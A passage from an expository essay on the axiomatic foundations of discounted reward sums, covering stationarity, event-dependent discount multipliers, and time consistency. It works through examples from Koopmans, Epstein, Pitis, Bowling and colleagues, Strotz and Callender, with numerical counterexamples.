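Koopmans also assumed that the utilities of all sequences fill an interval without gaps. Sequences with finite totals must take up the lower part of this interval, and those with infinite totals the upper part. The lower part has no highest point, since we can always improve a sequence with a finite total by raising its first payment slightly. The upper part has no lowest point, since we can always make a sequence with an infinite total slightly worse by lowering a payment. But this is impossible, because the point where the two parts meet has to belong to one of them.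 So no sequence can have an infinite total, which means that r must have a ceiling.

Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility, published in 1954, have the same flaw, which Peter Fishburn discovered.

The theorem is meant to derive r and γ from the agent's ranking, so we can't repair it by asking her to rank only the sequences whose discounted totals are finite. Those totals depend on r and γ. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker avoid this circularity with two conditions that refer only to preferences. The first is tail robustness. The second, constant-equivalence, requires every sequence that the agent ranks to be exactly as good as having some single event forever.

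These conditions also let us extend the sum to sequences that never settle down. Suppose x is exactly as good as having e forever, and let d be any event that is worse than e when repeated forever. By tail robustness, if we cut x off at a distant enough date and continue with d, the result is still better than having d forever. We already know how to value sequences that end this way, so the total for x can't be lower than the total for e forever. The same argument with better events in place of d shows that it can't be higher.

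The repaired theorem works in both directions. Let the agent rank any collection of sequences that includes all the eventually constant ones. She ranks them by a discounted sum, with a continuous r that is not constant and a γ between 0 and 1, if and only if her preferences meet the following conditions:

- They are complete and transitive.
- They are continuous over sequences that eventually become constant.
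- The first event matters at least sometimes.
- They satisfy constant-equivalence and tail robustness.
- They satisfy initial-tradeoff independence and stationarity.

Her preferences determine γ exactly. They determine r up to the choice of zero and unit.

The rewards no longer need to be bounded, but discounting must shrink them faster than they can grow. If payments can double at every step and r(x) = √x, rewards can grow by a factor of √2 per step. The discounted total is finite only if γ√2 is below 1, so γ must be less than about 0.707.

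The theorem still requires a range of events without gaps. Amounts of money form such a range, but the five cells in the robot's corridor do not, so the theorem does not directly cover many problems in computer science textbooks. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's approach to lotteries, which can provide a continuous range of options even with only a few events.

### When nothing is discounted

The repaired theorem excludes γ = 1, yet textbooks list the undiscounted sum as one of two possible forms. They can do so because stationarity makes the weights powers of γ, and the argument against γ = 1 applies only to sequences that never end. If every sequence ends, the undiscounted total is finite, so we can use it to compare sequences. *Rational Decisions* ensures that sequences end by using either a fixed time limit or a final state that the agent is certain to reach eventually. For sequences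 that never end, the slides suggest discounting or maximising the average reward per step.

However, the theorem does not directly support the undiscounted sum for finite sequences. Stationarity compares a sequence with its tail, and if all sequences have the same finite length, the tails are one step too short to belong to the same ranking. Wakker (1988), in *Derived strengths of preference relations on coordinates*, notes that Koopmans's proof requires infinitely many dates and offers a separate result for finitely many.

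Mathematicians have proposed several replacements for the total when sequences are endless and rewards aren't discounted. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, compares four of them, using an example in which an agent chooses between two streams of rewards. Stream A is 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ..., and stream B is the same stream with a reward of c added in front, which gives c, 2, 0, 2, 0, .... If c = 0.5, A's running total is ahead of B's by 1.5 after one step, behind by 0.5 after two, ahead by 1.5 after three, and so on.

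| Criterion | When A is at least as good as B | Result for c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | In the long run, A's running total does not fall below B's | No ranking, because the lead keeps changing hands |
| Average reward | In the long run, A's average reward per step is at least B's | Tie, because both average 1 |
| Average overtaking | In the long run, A's average lead in running totals is at least 0 | A is better, by an average of 0.5 |
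| 1-optimality | As γ rises towards 1, A's discounted lead does not stay below 0 | A is better, because the lead approaches 0.5 |

The overtaking criterion is intuitive but can leave an agent without a best policy, as it does here. The average reward criterion ignores too much, since it would rank the streams equally even if c were a million. The last two criteria avoid both problems, and they agree whenever a Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions. Both would rank B higher if c were above 1.

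All of these criteria except average reward satisfy five axioms that Jonsson takes from earlier work. One is stationarity, another requires every improvement to count, and a third requires equal weight for all dates. An agent can therefore have stationary preferences over endless sequences without discounting. However, according to a result that Jonsson cites, no one can explicitly define a ranking that counts every improvement, gives equal weight to all dates and compares every pair of sequences of 0s and 1s. In practice, an agent who refuses to discount must give up completeness, which means she cannot compare some futures.

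## Is stationarity enough without a further assumption?

Stationarity alone does not limit preferences to discounted and undiscounted sums, contrary to the textbook claim, and a counterexample needs only three events.

Give each event two numbers. One is its reward r. The other is a multiplier m, above 0, which scales the value of everything that comes later:

U(x0, tail) = r(x0) + m(x0) U(tail).

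The discounted sum is the special case in which every event has the same multiplier, γ. Suppose instead that the multipliers differ:

| Event | Reward r | Multiplier m |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.9 |
| c | 1 | 0.9 |

We can think of m as the agent's chance of surviving the event. Then a is a thrilling day with a 50 per cent risk of death, while b is a dull day and c is a pleasant day, each with a 10 per cent risk of death.

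Her preferences are stationary because the shared first reward cancels out and a positive multiplier preserves the ranking of the tails, just as with an agent who discounts.

Whether she prefers a or b depends on the tail that follows. An endless run of c is worth 10, because 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. Before that tail, a gives 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and b gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she prefers b, avoiding the danger when a pleasant life lies ahead. An endless run of b is worth 0. Before that tail, a gives 1 and b gives 0, so she prefers a, taking the thrill when only dull days lie ahead.

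A discounted sum cannot produce this reversal for any choice of rewards and γ. If a and b are followed by the same tail, their totals differ by r(a) − r(b), which does not depend on the tail.

### A second counterexample

Koopmans's third postulate excludes this agent, because it requires that the ranking of first events not depend on the tail. But stationarity and that postulate together still don't imply that utility is a sum of rewards.

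Let each event be a payment of 0, 1 or 2, with a reward equal to the payment and a multiplier of 0.5 + 0.2r. The multipliers are then 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. No tail is worth less than 0, so a larger first payment is always better. The trouble appears when we compare two payments at a time:

U(2, 0, x) = 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 × U(x) = 2 + 0.45 U(x)

U(1, 1, x) = 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 × U(x) = 1.7 + 0.49 U(x)

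If only 0s follow, U(x) is 0 and the agent prefers 2 then 0 to 1 then 1. If 2s follow forever, U(x) is 20 and she prefers 1 then 1, because its total is 11.5 and the total for 2 then 0 is 11. In a discounted sum, the later rewards would cancel out of this comparison.

This example also refutes the version of the claim that starts from sequences of rewards, as Louppe's lecture course does. Here events with the same reward always have the same multiplier, unlike a and c in the first counterexample, and the preferences still do not fit a sum.

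Larry Epstein identified this kind of exception in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* (1983). He notes that if the multiplier is a constant plus a multiple of the reward, the agent's ranking of first events can be independent of the future even if her utility isn't additive. A condition on the first date alone is too weak, so Koopmans needed his extra postulate about the first two dates.

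### What lotteries add

When sequences are certain, stationarity allows U(a, x) to be any increasing function of U(x). If the agent also ranks lotteries over sequences, and adding the same first event to every sequence doesn't change that ranking either, the function's graph must be a straight line.

Let P and Q be lotteries over tails, and let (a, P) mean that a happens for certain and P then determines the rest. The condition is

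(a, P) ≽ (a, Q) if and only if P ≽ Q.

To see what follows, pick a good tail g and a bad tail w, and set U(g) = 1 and U(w) = 0. Take a tail x with a utility of 0.7. It is exactly as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of g and a 30 per cent chance of w. By the condition, a followed by x is exactly as good as a followed by that lottery. Therefore

U(a, x) = 0.7 U(a, g) + 0.3 U(a, w) = U(a, w) + 0.7 [U(a, g) − U(a, w)].

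The same steps work with any other utility in place of 0.7. If we write r(a) for U(a, w) and m(a) for the gap in square brackets, we get

U(a, x) = r(a) + m(a) U(x).

A shorter proof uses the fact that an agent's ranking of lotteries fixes her utilities except for their origin and scale. She ranks tail lotteries the same way with or without a in front, so r(a) is the change of origin and m(a) is the change of scale. The proof treats each first event separately and does not relate m(a) to m(b), which is the gap in the textbook argument.

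Epstein proved this formula for lotteries over infinite consumption streams. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, proved it for finite sequences of moves between states, and they call the condition on lotteries memorylessness. The economists' theorems about separable dates don't apply directly to this case because they assume that any event can follow any other, whereas each move in a Markov decision process must start in the state where the previous one ended.

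Stationarity for lotteries is a stronger condition than stationarity for riskless sequences. Consider someone who ranks finite sequences by their undiscounted total but ranks lotteries by the expected square root of that total. Her preferences over riskless sequences are stationary. Offered a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9, she takes the sure 4 (a value of 2 against 1.5). But if a reward of 100 comes first, she takes the gamble (about 10.22 against 10.20). She takes more risk when she is richer, which violates stationarity for lotteries, although many people would find her attitude to risk sensible.

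When multipliers differ, an event's reward also loses some of its meaning, because shifting all utilities by the same amount can change the order of the rewards. Subtracting 5 from the utility of every endless sequence in the first example changes no preferences, but to keep the formula true, we must also subtract 5(1 − m) from each reward. The rewards of a, b and c become −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so b's reward is now higher than a's, though it was lower before. With a constant multiplier, the same shift would lower all rewards equally and preserve their order.

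Epstein gives an extreme example in which the reward is −1 at every level of consumption above subsistence. The agent still prefers to consume more, because that lowers the multiplier and so reduces the weight of future −1s. Someone who looked only at her rewards would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care how much she consumes. The multiplier for consumption c is 2.25/(1 + √c)², so consuming 1 unit forever is worth about −2.29 and consuming 4 units forever is worth about −1.33.

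### Can a multiplier exceed 1?

The derivation shows only that m is positive. Epstein also proved that it must be below 1. Suppose an event has a multiplier of 1.2, and two tails differ in utility by 1. If we put the event in front of both tails fifty times, the difference grows to about 9,100, and further repetitions make it as large as we like. But Epstein's assumptions imply that utility is bounded, so the multiplier can't be above 1. Under the same assumptions, a multiplier of exactly 1 would make the agent indifferent between all streams.

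Epstein calls the result an "intriguing demonstration" of the idea that uncertainty contributes to impatience. Earlier work by Koopmans and others, without lotteries, had established impatience only for some kinds of consumption stream, while Epstein's theorem establishes it for all of them. Lotteries contribute to this result by producing the straight line that lets us speak of a multiplier, but the rest comes from the bound on utility. An agent who doesn't rank every endless stream has less reason to accept that bound.

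Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, rejects Epstein's argument because it requires the agent to rank sequences that could never happen. He compares this to asking a chess program to evaluate the same opening move played again and again. In his own framework, the agent ranks prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy. A prospect therefore includes what might have happened as well as what did, so two journeys that went equally well can still differ as prospects if one of them took a serious risk.

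Pitis starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and adds three axioms:

- The agent does not care what a policy would do in situations that cannot arise.
- Her ranking of plans just before an action agrees with her ranking of the lotteries over prospects that the action leads to (dynamic consistency).
- What a policy does in the very distant future makes almost no difference to its utility (horizon continuity).

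He also assumes that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the date or on earlier history. Together with dynamic consistency, this assumption serves as stationarity. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) drops the assumption but keeps a form of dynamic consistency.

From these premises Pitis derives

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)].

Here the agent takes action a in state s, moves to a new state s′ and then follows policy Π. E is the expected value over the new states. Γ is the multiplier, which may depend on both the state and the action. It may exceed 1, as long as the weight on rewards eventually shrinks toward zero in the distant future.

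One of his examples shows how this is possible. An agent tries to stay on a high path beside a cliff, but at each step has a 50 per cent chance of slipping to a lower path, from which its plan is worth 80. Each attempt to stay has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2. If X is the value of trying to stay high until it slips, then

X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80),

which gives X = 182.5. Staying high forever would have an infinite total, but the probability that this happens is zero. The multiplier of 1.2 combines with the 50 per cent chance of staying to give an effective factor of 0.6 per step.

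So whether the multiplier must be below 1 depends on which sequences the agent has to rank. Pitis's answer seems better for an agent in a known environment. But if its designer later moves it somewhere with firmer footing, where it can stay on the path indefinitely, the same reward and multiplier no longer give a finite total.

In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) finds a further difficulty with multipliers above 1. He applies expected utility only to chance in the environment and lets an agent place extra value on being able to choose for itself, so that a choice between two equally good options is worth more than either option alone. The same formula with event-dependent multipliers still follows for fixed plans. But if some multipliers exceed 1 and the bonus for choice is too large, the bonuses can compound until the equation has no finite solution. Pitis again uses horizon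 continuity to exclude this.

### The cliff example

A multiplier above 1 isn't needed to break the discounted sum. Pitis's main example has an agent that walks along the cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities to seven plans, and we can try to reproduce them with one reward for each move and a fixed γ of 0.9:

| Plan | Assigned utility | Utility with γ = 0.9 |
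|---|---|---|
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start high, jump to the middle, then to the low path | 70 | 70 |
| Start in the middle and jump to the low path | 80 | 80 |
| Stay high for one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay in the middle for one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |

The last four plans determine the rewards for staying. Staying in the middle for one step and then following a plan worth 80 is worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying high for one step and then following a plan worth 70 is worth 60, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. If the agent collects these rewards forever, the totals are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path. This makes the high path 10 worse than the middle one, when it should be 50 better.

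Changing γ doesn't help. For any γ below 1, the reward per step for staying in the middle exceeds the reward for staying high by 10(1 − γ). Over an endless walk, the discounted differences add up to 10(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 10, so the high path is 10 worse.

With separate multipliers, all seven utilities fit. For example, Pitis gives staying high a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5. Staying high for one step and then jumping twice is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying high forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

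The utilities are invented, and no one has explained why an agent should have them. Pitis claims only that they don't look irrational. But they satisfy all his axioms, so anyone who wants to exclude them must defend a further principle.

One could also reply that the mistake is harmless. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the right value to the agent's best policy and to every one-step departure from it. For the cliff, these are the rewards we have just calculated, and an agent on the high path that maximizes them correctly jumps down twice. An agent that always finds the best policy therefore needs no variable multipliers.

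But real agents often fail to find the best policy. Suppose an agent on the high path never discovers that it can reach the low one, and has to choose between staying and moving permanently to the middle path. With γ fixed at 0.9, staying is worth −30 and moving is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so it moves. With the multipliers Pitis suggests, staying is worth 50 and moving is worth −2. The fixed discount factor therefore leads the agent to give up a good plan for a bad one.

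### What makes the multiplier constant

Suppose a fair coin decides the outcome of each of two lotteries. In the first, heads gives a followed by x, and tails gives b followed by y. In the second, heads gives a followed by y, and tails gives b followed by x. Both lotteries offer an even chance of starting with a or b, and an even chance of continuing with x or y. They differ only in which continuation follows which first event.

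The difference between their expected utilities is

½ [m(a) − m(b)] × [U(x) − U(y)].

If the agent prefers some tail to another, this is zero for every x and y exactly when m(a) = m(b). So the multiplier is constant if and only if she is indifferent between the two lotteries for every pair of first events and every pair of tails.

The agent in the first example fails this test. Let x be an endless run of c and y an endless run of b. The first lottery is worth (6 + 0)/2 = 3 and the second is worth (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so she prefers the second, which pairs the dangerous day with the dull future and the safe day with the pleasant one. To value sequences by a discounted sum, she would have to be indifferent to correlations between what happens now and what happens later. Stationarity does not require this indifference, and it isn't obvious that a sensible person would have it.

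Epstein instead assumes that the agent's ranking of lotteries over the first two dates does not depend on what she consumes afterwards. This condition is a version of Koopmans's extra postulate, adapted to lotteries. It excludes the agent who compared 2 then 0 with 1 then 1, and together with Epstein's earlier assumptions it implies a discounted sum with a single discount factor between 0 and 1. Epstein warns that the condition has severe effects, though it may look mild. The agent's attitude to risk on any set of dates cannot depend on what happens on the others, and her rate of impatience must be the same however rich or poor she is.

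Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a stronger axiom they call additivity. Memorylessness lets us replace the shared past of two whole lotteries without changing their ranking. Additivity extends this to the past in a single branch of each lottery, as long as the two branches are equally likely, even if the other branches differ.

A coin toss shows how strong this is. Hiking on heads and nothing on tails is clearly as good as nothing on heads and hiking on tails. By additivity, we can put a train journey in front of whatever happens on heads. The agent must then be indifferent between these two lotteries:

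- heads gives the journey and then hiking, and tails gives nothing;
- heads gives the journey alone, and tails gives hiking alone.

If the outcome "nothing" has utility 0, the first lottery is worth ½ [r + m U(hiking)] and the second is worth ½ [r + U(hiking)], where r is the journey's reward and m is the factor it applies to the utility of what follows. The two are equal only if m = 1. An agent who discounts (m < 1) would choose the second lottery, because the hiking starts sooner.

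Additivity therefore produces only the undiscounted sum. To recover discounting, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh change the environment so that it has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step. Later rewards then count for less because the agent is less likely to survive to receive them. If the chance of ending varies between events, the same change can reproduce the multipliers in the first example, where m was a chance of survival. So a designer who can describe death as part of the environment may be able to keep a plain sum. This does not work for multipliers above 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

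### An axiom with the discount factor inside it

Bowling and colleagues wanted one axiom that would cover both discounted and undiscounted rewards. They call it temporal γ-indifference. For a transition t and any two histories A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

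The axiom means that the agent prefers "t then A" to "t then B" by γ(t) times as much as she prefers A to B, but it expresses this as a choice between lotteries. For example, suppose A is worth 6, B is worth 3, γ(t) is 0.5 and t has a reward of 1. The probabilities are then ⅔ and ⅓. The first lottery is worth ⅔ × (1 + 3) + ⅓ × 3 = 3⅔, and the second is also worth ⅔ × (1 + 1.5) + ⅓ × 6 = 3⅔.

Their main theorem is that an agent satisfies this axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions if and only if

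u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. The proof takes only a few lines. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the indifference rearranges directly into the formula.

The discount factor can still vary from one transition to the next. Bowling and colleagues count this as a cumulative sum of rewards, because each reward can be weighted by the product of the factors for all earlier transitions. By that definition, even the agent with the three events maximises a sum. But the weight on an event depends on which events came before it, so the total is not the textbook formula with one γ.

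They also prove that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may exceed 1, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. The first equivalence requires γ(t) to be above 0, because after a transition with a factor of 0, the agent is indifferent between all futures, which violates memorylessness. The axiom alone therefore adds only an upper bound of 1 on γ(t) to what stationarity for lotteries already implies. To get a constant discount factor, we have to specify one in the axiom.

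So the axiom describes precisely which agents have preferences that fit the formula, but it is a poor argument for becoming one of them. Someone who doubts that her impatience should be the same after every event will doubt the axiom for the same reason. Bowling and colleagues don't claim it is a good argument, since they aim to state what the reward hypothesis requires. *The syntax and semantics of goals* points out that they also need assumptions to connect preferences over histories with preferences over policies. In their account, one policy is at least as good as another if the agent likes the histories it produces at least as much at every length from some point on.

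The axiom is more useful for measurement. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and factors from an agent's choices by finding the utility of each transition once and twice in a row. If t is worth r once, it is worth r + γ(t)r twice, so the ratio of the two utilities is 1 + γ(t). In the first example, a is worth 1 once and 1.5 twice, which gives a factor of 0.5. For c the utilities are 1 and 1.9, which gives a factor of 0.9. Since these factors differ, no single discount factor is enough. The ratio is undefined for b because its reward is 0, but we can use the utility of b followed by c instead.

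Two papers write the constant into the axiom. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls its version fixed discount indifference and uses it to study objectives with one discount factor. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, do the same for agents who violate continuity. Such an agent might consider some disaster so bad that no benefit could justify even a tiny extra chance of it. No single number can represent her preferences, so her rewards are lists of numbers, which she compares entry by entry, starting with the first. The first entry could measure safety and the second performance, in which case performance would matter only between equally safe options.

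For these agents, memorylessness again produces a reward and a multiplier for each event, but the multiplier is a matrix that acts on the whole list. Future safety can affect the performance entry, but future performance can never affect the safety entry. Shakerinava and colleagues also restate memorylessness to allow events after which nothing matters. When they replace memorylessness with γ-indifference for a single γ, each entry becomes an ordinary discounted sum with that γ.

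## Must a rational agent have stationary preferences?

Russell thinks a rational agent need not have stationary preferences. In *Human Compatible* he writes that no law requires a person's preferences between experiences to follow a sum of momentary values. On his account, researchers first maximised sums of rewards for mathematical convenience. The assumptions that justify the practice came later, and they "need not hold in reality". He imagines Harriet choosing between two sequences of pleasure, one with a value of 10 at each of five moments and the other with values of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0. The first has the larger total, 50 against 40, but Harriet may prefer the second, perhaps because she cares about the maximum.

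He also objects that stationarity leaves no room for preferences that change over time, as people's preferences do.

Harriet can choose the sequence with the peak and still have stationary preferences. Her choice is incompatible with adding up the pleasure values themselves, but a reward can be any function of an event. If her reward is the square of the pleasure, the steady sequence is worth 5 × 100 = 500 and the sequence with the peak is worth 1,600. We need to know her reason to tell whether she violates stationarity. If she judges sequences by their maximum, like the climber who cares only about her highest mountain, she does violate it, and it is hard to say what mistake she has made.

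### Can a stationary agent change her mind?

The objection about changing preferences fails against the textbook definition of stationarity, which restricts the ordering an agent has at one moment and implies nothing about her ordering the next day. Carla, who discounts by a factor of 0.9 on Wednesday and 0.5 on Thursday, has stationary preferences on both days even though her patience has changed. Someone could likewise prefer chocolate ice cream at twenty and coffee ice cream at forty, and have a stationary ordering at both ages.

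The objection succeeds if we also require either time invariance or time consistency. Time invariance rules out changes in her preferences directly, because it means she ranks futures the same way at every date. Time consistency rules them out when combined with stationarity. Suppose that on Wednesday she prefers chocolate to coffee for that day. Stationarity implies that on Wednesday she also prefers chocolate to coffee for Thursday, and time consistency implies that she still prefers chocolate when Thursday comes. The same argument works for every pair of futures, so her ranking can never change.

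Russell's worry also arises without any extra requirement. Suppose a twenty-year-old likes chocolate ice cream better than coffee, expects the reverse at forty, and wants her older self to enjoy dessert. She prefers chocolate for today and coffee for twenty years from now, whatever happens in between, so her present preferences are not stationary. If they were stationary, her tastes could still change, but she would have to plan her forties around her current tastes. She could avoid this only by describing the events differently, for example as "eating an ice cream she enjoys".

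### Strotz and the broken plan

The economists who introduced discounting did not claim that rationality requires it. The philosopher Craig Callender recounts in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* that Samuelson rejected any ethical use of his formula, and that Ramsey in 1928 called discounting future utility "ethically indefensible". In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (2022), Callender attributes the formula's authority to a 1955 paper by the economist Robert Strotz.

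Strotz asked when a person who keeps re-evaluating her plans would "confirm his earlier choices" and carry them out. In his model, she has a limited stock to consume and weights the utility of consumption at each date by how far away that date is. Her best plan spreads the stock so that consuming a little more would add the same discounted utility at every date.

Suppose a hiker has 11 litres of water for three days. The utility of each day's water is the logarithm of the amount, so each extra litre matters less than the one before. She weights the utility of a day that is d days away by 1/(1 + d), which gives the three days weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. To maximize the weighted sum, she divides the water in proportion to the weights and plans to drink 6, 3 and 2 litres. The next morning she has 5 litres left, but her weights for the two remaining days are now 1 and 1/2. She drinks 3⅓ litres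 instead of 3 and leaves 1⅔ instead of 2 for the last day.

Suppose another hiker halves the weight for each day of delay and has 7 litres. She plans to drink 4, 2 and 1. The next morning she divides the remaining 3 litres into 2 and 1, as she planned.

We can see why constant discounting is special by writing D(d) for the weight on a reward d days away, with D(0) = 1. From today's point of view, the weight on day 31 is D(31)/D(30) times the weight on day 30. When day 30 arrives, the same ratio is D(1)/D(0), or just D(1). To guarantee that her plans survive, the two ratios must be equal, and so must the ratios for every other pair of neighbouring days. Each weight is then D(1) times the one before it, so

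D(d) = D(1)ᵈ.

D(1) is the discount factor γ. Economists call this exponential discounting, and Strotz proved that no other discount function guarantees consistent choices.

The same problem arises with money. Suppose someone values a payment at its amount divided by 1 plus the number of days she must wait. She prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because 100 is more than 110/2 = 55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 ≈ 3.44 is more than 100/31 ≈ 3.23. If she keeps using this rule, she will be indifferent when the smaller payment is nine days away and will prefer it once it is closer.

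A trader could exploit her. Suppose she is due to receive $100 on day 30. Today she would pay ten cents to exchange it for $110 on day 31. On day 30 she would pay $40 to reverse the exchange, since $60 immediately is worth more to her than $110 tomorrow. She ends up with $59.90, but she would have had $100 if she had refused both trades.

This is a good reason to avoid such reversals, but it doesn't prove that anyone open to them is irrational. The trader profits only if the agent fails to see the second trade coming. Callender adds the case of someone who discounts by 5 per cent at every step except one, where she discounts by 4.99 per cent. In principle a trader could exploit her too. But if she has good reason to think that nobody will exploit so small a difference, it is hard to see what is wrong with her preferences.

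Strotz also assumes that the value of a plan is a weighted sum of utilities at different dates, and asks which weights a consistent planner can use. His answer gives us a reason to keep γ constant if we are already adding up rewards, but it doesn't justify adding them up.

### Any two imply the third

To get from broken plans to stationarity, we need to know how stationarity relates to time consistency and time invariance. Let a be Wednesday's event, and let x and y be two possible tails. An agent can compare them in three ways:

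| Comparison | When she makes it | Her options |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Wednesday | a followed by x, or a followed by y |
| Actual | Thursday, after a has happened | x or y, starting at once |
| Immediate | Wednesday | x or y, starting at once |

Time consistency means that the planned and actual comparisons always agree. Time invariance means that the actual and immediate comparisons always agree. Stationarity means that the planned and immediate comparisons always agree. If any two of these conditions hold, all three comparisons agree, so the third condition also holds. Halevy stated this result in 2015 for single dated outcomes. The argument works for every choice of a, x and y and can start on any day.

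If the agent is never indifferent, each comparison has only two possible outcomes. So if the three comparisons do not all agree, one differs from the other two, and exactly two of the conditions fail for that choice.

Ana, Ben and Carla, who chose between 10 on Thursday and 15 on Friday, each choose differently in one of the three comparisons than in the other two. Ana's planned choice differs, because she plans to wait but would take the 10 whenever she could have it at once. Ben's immediate choice differs, because he keeps his weights attached to calendar days. Carla's actual choice differs, because she becomes less patient overnight.

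Ben is consistent without being stationary, and the person with the $100 could be too. Suppose she sets her weights today and keeps them attached to the same calendar days. On day 30 she still weights the two payments by 1/31 and 1/32, so she waits for the $110, and the trader cannot sell her the second exchange.

Callender concludes that stationarity has lost its main support. Economists sometimes call a violation of stationarity a "static reversal", but the agent holds the two conflicting preferences at the same moment, and a real reversal is a change in preference over time. The violation leads to a real reversal only if her preferences are also time invariant, and experiments suggest that many people's are not.

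Callender doubts that stationarity is compelling in its own right, the way transitivity is for many people. Suppose you prefer fish-vegetables-fish to vegetables-fish-vegetables over three evenings, but never want fish twice in a row. If both plans follow a fish dinner tonight, you will prefer the one that starts with vegetables. He stipulates that you would enjoy the second fish dinner as much as the first, so your preference doesn't come from expecting to be tired of fish. You just like a certain pattern, and that doesn't seem irrational.

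The condition seems more plausible if only pleasure matters. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that if one tail contains more total pleasure than another, adding the same earlier pleasure to both doesn't change that. But this assumes that only the total matters. Schwarz adds that someone who cares only about pleasure might reasonably prefer a steady level to a wildly fluctuating one.

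Work on reinforcement learning usually defends consistency instead. Pitis compares his axiom of dynamic consistency to Koopmans's stationarity, but applies it only before and after an agent chooses an action, not before and after she learns the outcome of a chance event. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) uses a similar axiom to rule out a procrastinator whose preferences about tomorrow's actions change when tomorrow comes. By Halevy's result, such an axiom implies stationarity only when combined with time invariance. Pitis gets time invariance from a separate assumption that dates and earlier history don't matter. That assumption is reasonable for many models, but rationality doesn't require it.

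### An argument from neutrality

Callender's *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* takes a different route to stationarity. The paper starts from temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a good or a harm has no importance in itself. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls defended this view but allowed that timing can matter indirectly, for example because distant events are less certain.

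Callender splits the view into tensed and tenseless neutrality. Tensed neutrality, which he identifies with time consistency, means that where "now" falls should not matter, so your preference between two dated outcomes should stay the same as they approach. Tenseless neutrality, which he identifies with time invariance, means that calendar dates should not matter, so your preferences should stay the same if we move both the outcomes and the present to a later date. Together they imply stationarity, and with the usual axioms for dated outcomes they imply exponential discounting.

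A person can satisfy both principles with any constant discount rate, including zero, so the argument does not determine how much to discount. To require a rate of zero, Callender would need a stricter principle on which delivery times never matter. Under that principle, someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would have to prefer it even if the blue car came today and the red one in a hundred years.

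Callender also discusses objections to each half. People can rationally change their tastes, so time consistency may be a fair requirement only while preferences are stable. Calendar dates also matter to people. Strotz's example was champagne, which he valued much more on his birthday than afterwards. Callender favours a reply from Steele (2021), who treats birthday champagne as a different good from champagne on any other day. The date then affects the utility of the outcome rather than the discounting, as it did in Strotz's treatment.

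But this reply does not cover the diner who dislikes eating fish twice in a row. She doesn't care what the date is or how far away dinner is, so she seems neutral in both senses. Yet she violates time invariance, because her ranking of dinners from tonight onwards depends on what she ate yesterday. Tenseless neutrality therefore implies time invariance only if we also assume separability, which means that her ranking of dinners on some nights doesn't depend on what she eats on the others.

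Schwarz makes the same diagnosis of the occasional wine drinker in *Time consistency and stationarity*. Only the surrounding days differ, so her preferences don't really reverse. He finds time consistency somewhat appealing, though he isn't fully convinced that rationality requires it. He sees no appeal in stationarity.

Callender's model, like Strotz's, multiplies the utility of each date by a weight and adds the results. His argument is therefore best read as a defence of a constant discount factor for people whose utilities are already additive across dates.

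### Does the shape of a life matter?

Whether they should add up depends on separability across time. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Under weak separability, your ranking of what happens on any single day does not depend on the other days. Strong separability extends this to any group of days, and Debreu's theorem uses it to derive a sum.

Many people reject stationarity for whole lives. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that the value of a life depends on its shape, not just on the sum of how well it goes at each moment. A person may prefer a life that starts poor and ends rich to one that starts rich and ends poor, even if the good years are equally good in both.

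Suppose one life has nine stages with values 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and another has the same values in reverse. Both add up to 45. A person who adds up the values without discounting is indifferent between the two lives, and one who discounts prefers the life that declines. A discount factor above 1 would favour the life that improves, but only because it gives later stages more weight, which is different from caring about improvement.

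To see the difference, suppose someone values a life by its total plus a bonus of 5 if it never gets worse. She has to choose how three decades will go:

| Sequence of decades | Total | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 9 | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| 7, 4, 9 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 9, then 4, 6, 9 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 9, then 7, 4, 9 | 29 | 0 | 29 |

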